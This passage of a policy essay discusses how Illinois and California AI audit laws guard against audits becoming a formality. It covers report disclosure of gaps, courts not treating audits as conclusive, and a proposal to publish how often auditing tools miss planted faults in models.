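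A more lasting worry is that audits will become a formality. The Illinois audit examines whether a developer complies with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework. Automated tools could make this worse. If a developer runs the same auditing tool as its auditor and corrects only what the tool finds, the official audit will find no problems and provide almost no new information, because both checks miss the same things.

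California's laws contain two safeguards against this. AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe what the auditor didn't examine and any important gaps in the evidence or access. If the company releases the report, readers can then tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier version that would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. This would have given developers a strong incentive to look for the certificate that was easiest to get.

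Neither state requires auditors to show how often their tools miss a fault. An auditor could measure this on models with planted faults that the tool's developer has never seen, and publish the result with each report. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would probably understate how often the tool misses faults, but a tool that missed most of the planted ones would clearly not be good enough to justify a clean report.
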